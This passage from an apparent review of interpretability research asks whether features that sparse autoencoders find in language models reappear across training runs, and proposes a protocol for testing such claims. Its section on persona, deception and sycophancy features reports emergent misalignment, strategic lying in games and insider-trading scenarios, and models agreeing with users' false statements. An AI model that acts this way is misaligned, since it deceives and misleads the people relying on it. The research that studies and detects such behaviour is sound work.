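| A circuit runs through named latents | Matched latents with the same connections | Mostly fails |

### Existence, absence and completeness

One independent match is enough to support a claim that a feature exists, but it is weak evidence that the feature's description is right. Several studies had reported latents for reasoning, selected by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated this selection in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, each time taking the 100 latents that best separated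 the two kinds of text. Every combination produced candidates, so a researcher who checked only whether other dictionaries also contain "reasoning latents" would have confirmed the claim 22 times.

They then inserted a few of each candidate's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this alone made 45–90% of the candidates activate significantly more strongly. For 248 of the others, a language model wrote ordinary text that activated the candidate, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

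Ma and colleagues suggest a cause that many SAEs could share. Suppose reasoning text contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along one direction, and varied content of total size $b$ spread over $n$ other directions. A sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$ removes any component smaller than $\lambda/2$. As $n$ grows, the content's component along each direction shrinks to about $b/\sqrt{n}$, while the cue stays the same size. With $\lambda = 0.5b$, the SAE retains at most 48% of the content's squared size when $n = 16$, and at most 0.3% when $n = 144$. This model is simplified, and a determined search for counterexamples might disqualify some useful latents too. The tests also do not rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents.

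A more modest claim about reasoning did pass a seed check. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences of a model's reasoning into categories with an SAE of only 15 latents. When the researchers retrained it with five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents matched with a cosine similarity above 0.7. An SAE this narrow was likely to be stable, and the result doesn't show that 15 is the right number of categories. The token-insertion test would be a sensible next check on the category descriptions.

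It is much harder to establish that a feature is absent. If each run had a 75% chance of including a feature, three runs would all miss it only 1.6% of the time. But if the chance were 10%, ten runs would all miss it 35% of the time, and nobody knows the chance for a feature that no run has found.

Different runs can also miss the same feature for the same reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". SAEs trained on these sentences tended to learn only the stronger of two attributes that the network uses, even when it was only slightly stronger. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion and reproduced it in toy models.

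If a dictionary's list of features were complete, further runs would add nothing to it. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any other dictionary, so claims of completeness currently fail.

### Units, regions and circuits

If a feature is a basic unit, it should reappear undivided in other dictionaries. Comparisons between dictionaries of different widths already count against this, and so do comparisons where only the seed changes. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, rewrote each decoder direction of one SAE for Pythia 70M as a combination of a few directions from another SAE. A single direction was enough for only 20% of them.

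Claims about regions are more likely to survive because they don't depend on how a dictionary divides the region. For example, the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 occupy similar subspaces in different runs. These claims are also weaker, because a subspace of several hundred dimensions can contain a lot of information that the network never uses.

A circuit claim names latents at several layers and describes how they influence one another. Researchers often summarise these influences in an attribution graph, which gives the effect of a small change in each latent's activation on the encoder scores of latents in a later layer. For neighbouring layers, the graph is a product of three matrices:

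$$W = E\,J\,D$$

$D$ contains the decoder directions of the earlier SAE, $E$ contains the encoder rows of the later one, and $J$ describes how the network passes small changes from one layer to the next. Since $J$ is a property of the network, graphs from two seeds differ only through $D$ and $E$. If $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$ for some matrices $M$ and $N$, then $W_A = N W_B M$, and researchers can compute one graph from the other without matching any latents.

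Li tested how well one SAE's graph could be reconstructed from the latents of another SAE trained with a different seed, using six seeds in all. A score of 1 meant a perfect reconstruction, and 0 meant one no better than an empty graph. One-to-one matching scored 0.22, and combinations of a few latents scored 0.57. On the part of the graph containing only the first SAE's active latents, combinations scored 0.85 when they could use every latent in the other SAE, but 0.47 when they could use only its active ones. Most of this drop came from latents just below the TopK cutoff. Restoring the tenth of the inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

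A latent's place in a circuit can therefore depend on whether it narrowly ranked among the top $k$. These results cover only two neighbouring layers of one small model, and they don't show whether a circuit explains the model's behaviour. They are still strong evidence against claims that a circuit runs through particular numbered latents. A claim that one region of activation space influences another is easier to defend.

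### Effects of ablation and steering

When Li ablated matched latents in image models, 12–70% of pairs had nearly the same effect, so researchers need to test each effect separately. A good description of a latent doesn't guarantee an effect. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models and compared their explanation scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with better explanations was also better for steering. When the researchers kept only the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation disappeared.

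How well steering works can also depend on the SAE's design. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, trained SAEs on a model that generates antibody sequences. Some TopK latents tracked which gene a sequence came from, but steering with them did not reliably produce sequences from that gene. Steering worked better with an Ordered SAE, which learns nested dictionaries so that its first latents capture the most general structure. The Ordered SAE was also four times narrower and was trained on much less data, so the ordering may not be the only reason.

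Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, argue that effects can be stable even when latents are not. They trained three small networks to solve each of six physical equations, such as the heat equation, and three SAEs with 512 latents for each network. Each network takes a position and a time and predicts the value there.

The SAEs barely agreed. The mean cosine similarity of matched pairs was 0.353, compared with about 0.27 for the best match between random directions in the same 128 dimensions. Only 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. The low agreement isn't surprising, because 77 to 141 latents fired at each point.

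For each physical quantity, Patil and colleagues ablated the latent whose activation correlated best with it, then measured the smallest share of the domain that contained 80% of the change in the output. This share averaged 32% for SAE latents and 59% for principal components. They report that the share was stable across retrained networks and conclude that localised effects are a property of the network, regardless of the dictionary.

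Their experiment does not test that conclusion. The published algorithm uses only the first of each network's three SAEs for ablations, so it never compares localisation across SAE seeds on one network. The evidence for stability across networks is unclear. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists values from 0.11 to 0.33, which may include variation between physical quantities. By the paper's definition, the chosen latents were less localised than similarly active control latents for four of the six equations.

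There is a more basic problem with the measure. The network's output is a linear function of the activations that Patil and colleagues edited, so the change in the output at each point is

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{\text{out}}\, d_k)$$

The term in brackets is the same at every point, so a map of the ablation's effect is a rescaled map of where the latent fires. A localised effect shows only that the latent fires in a small region, which the sparsity penalty encourages with any seed. A better test would choose a latent for the same quantity in each of the three SAEs and check whether ablating each one changes the output in the same places.

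### Persona, deception and sycophancy features

The best-known safety finding of this kind comes from a single SAE. When OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues searched for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They selected the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most, steered with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. Steering towards a "toxic persona" latent made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

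The same latents worked in several misaligned versions of GPT-4o, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the search with a second GPT-4o dictionary. Outsiders would need access to the model's activations to try it. The steering result doesn't depend on such a repeat, because adding the direction changed the model's answers regardless of how the researchers found it. A second SAE could test whether the toxic persona is one feature or several, and whether another search would produce a similar list of ten latents.

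Studies of other models support the broader claim that features of this kind exist. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in four models, at rates from 17% to 35%. In all four, fine-tuning increased the activation of latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. Using different models makes this a demanding check, but it is also lenient, because latents need only fall into the same broad categories to count as agreeing.

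*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares two SAE designs on an "evil" persona. The top two latents in one design were about insulting speech and roleplay as evil characters, while the top two in the other were both about jailbroken AIs that produce harmful content. The researchers describe these as different aspects of the persona. Both results suggest that the model represents something related to the persona, but the two designs divide it into different latents.

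Evidence on deception is weaker. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents labelled as deception failed to detect strategic lying in a political game. The failure counts against those labels but doesn't show that the model had no internal representation of its lies. In insider-trading scenarios, the overall pattern of SAE latent activations separated refusals from compliance in both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model. Refusing and lying are different behaviours, so this is not a successful re-test of the deception latents.

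*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines whether sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's false statement, shares latents with lying. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 100 latents most associated with each behaviour had 41 in common, compared with about 0.15 expected by chance. The researchers also trained classifiers directly on the activations. The more closely a latent's direction aligned with a classifier's weights, the more strongly the latent tended to respond to the behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.76 for sycophancy and 0.69 for lying. But lying also shared 32 of its top 100 latents with classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so much of the overlap may reflect how the model evaluates statements in general.

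### How strict to be

Requiring a match in every run discards many features that recur fairly often. The table shows how often a feature passes different rules when researchers train three more SAEs, assuming the runs are independent.

| Rule | Feature with rate 0.75 | Feature with rate 0.3 | Artefact with rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in all three | 42% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Found in at least two | 84% | 22% | 0.7% |
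| Found in at least one | 98% | 66% | 14% |

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 candidates are real features with a reappearance rate of 0.75 and the other 500 are artefacts with a rate of 0.05. Requiring all three matches keeps about 211 real features and almost certainly no artefacts. Requiring at least two keeps about 422 real features and four artefacts, which is better for most purposes.

Even the two-match rule discards most features that rarely recur. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents had no counterparts, and some features that matter for safety may be rare because ordinary text seldom contains the behaviour they represent. Researchers searching for candidates can pool the latents from every run and test each separately. Agreement matters when they want to present a latent as a fact about the network.

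### Checks without an SAE

Researchers who have labelled examples of a concept can look for it directly, by training a classifier on the activations or by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. A classifier may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept, and it can find only what researchers thought to label. But it avoids the errors that a sparsity penalty introduces.

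Makelov and colleagues used labels to build a whole dictionary for their sentences about Mary and John, with features for each name and for the order of the names. They tested dictionaries by trying to change one attribute inside the network. As the standard, they took two prompts that differed only in that attribute and replaced one prompt's activation with the other's, which requires no dictionary. They then tried to produce the same change in the output by exchanging only a few dictionary features. The SAEs had interpretable features for the task but gave less control over the model than the labelled dictionary did.

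Researchers can also change the input. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, first matched latents to attributes that people had labelled in photographs, allowing up to three latents per attribute. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. For each pair, they calculated

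$$\text{score} = \delta_{\text{added}} - \delta_{\text{removed}}$$

Each $\delta$ is 1 if the attribute's latents start firing after the edit, −1 if they stop, and 0 if nothing changes. If the "spotted" latents start and the "plain" latents stop, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum.

The average score fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, whereas some existing measures of interpretability hardly changed. On the bird pictures, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as they got wider, up to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller width and then fell sharply. Many latents in the wider SAEs correlated with an attribute but did not respond when it changed, a problem that labels alone had missed.

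The edits are imperfect. Klotz and colleagues rechecked a sample of the bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter and rejected about 11%. Still, the same pairs could test any number of dictionaries, because they don't depend on how researchers match latents from one dictionary to another.

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a researcher finds a latent for legal prose in a TopK SAE and claims that ablating it makes legal text harder for the model to predict. The following protocol tests that claim. Its numbers are suggestions, and the researcher should choose final values before seeing any results.

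1. **Separate the text.** Use one set of documents to choose the latent, another to find its matches, and a third for the final scores. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that a search through thousands of latents will produce many correlations by chance.
2. **Train six more SAEs.** Three repeat the original recipe with a new seed and a new data order. The other three also change one thing each: a ReLU design, different training text, or twice the width. All six start from independent random weights.
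3. **Look for matches.** In each SAE, take the latent whose activations correlate best with the original's. Count it as a match if the correlation and the decoder cosine are both at least 0.7 on the third set of documents. Each group of three SAEs passes if at least two contain a match.
4. **Test the description.** Write 200 pairs of passages with the same content in legal and plain English, and insert a few legal words into half of the plain versions. The latent should fire on at least 80% of the legal passages and at most 20% of each kind of plain passage. With 200 legal passages, the standard error at 80% is about three percentage points.
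5. **Test the effect.** Ablate the original latent and each match on the same documents, and compare the changes in the model's predictions. As in Li's output test, the error should be at most 0.25. The ablations should also harm predictions of legal text more than ablating ten other latents that are about as active.
6. **Run controls.** Repeat steps 3 and 5 with each latent's second-best match and with an SAE whose decoder directions stay random. If these pass about as often as the real matches, the thresholds are too loose.
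7. **Check without an SAE.** Subtract the average activation on the plain passages from the average on the legal ones, remove the resulting direction from the network's activations, and see whether legal text again becomes harder to predict.

Step 2 uses two groups because repeats of one recipe can share a fault. Suppose that a real feature has a 75% chance of appearing in each repeat and a 50% chance in each changed SAE. Suppose also that an artefact of the original recipe has chances of 50% and 15%. If the runs are otherwise independent, the possible results are:

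| Result of step 3 | Real feature | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups pass | 42% | 3% |
| Only the repeats pass | 42% | 47% |
| The repeats fail | 16% | 50% |

If a feature passes in both groups, the odds that it is real rise about 14-fold. If it passes only in the repeats, the odds barely change, even though it has recurred in at least two of three runs. Fewer than half of real features pass in both groups.

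Reports should give counts for each group and each test instead of a single verdict. Three matches in three repeats are not conclusive, because a feature with a reappearance rate of only 0.37 would match in all three 5% of the time. To support a rate of at least 0.8 with the same confidence, a researcher would need 14 matches in 14 runs.

If no single latent in an SAE matches the original, the researcher can check whether up to three of its latents together reproduce the original's firing. They should choose the group on the second set of documents and score it on the third, because a group can fit by chance more easily than one latent. A report of partial agreement might read: "The latent recurred in three of three repeats and one of three changed SAEs. In the wider SAE, three latents together reproduced its firing. All four matching latents passed the description test, but only two had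 the same effect when ablated. Removing the direction found without an SAE also made legal text harder to predict." This would support the claims that the network represents legal prose and uses it to predict legal text, but not that the latent is a basic unit or that ablating a matching latent in another dictionary will have the same effect.
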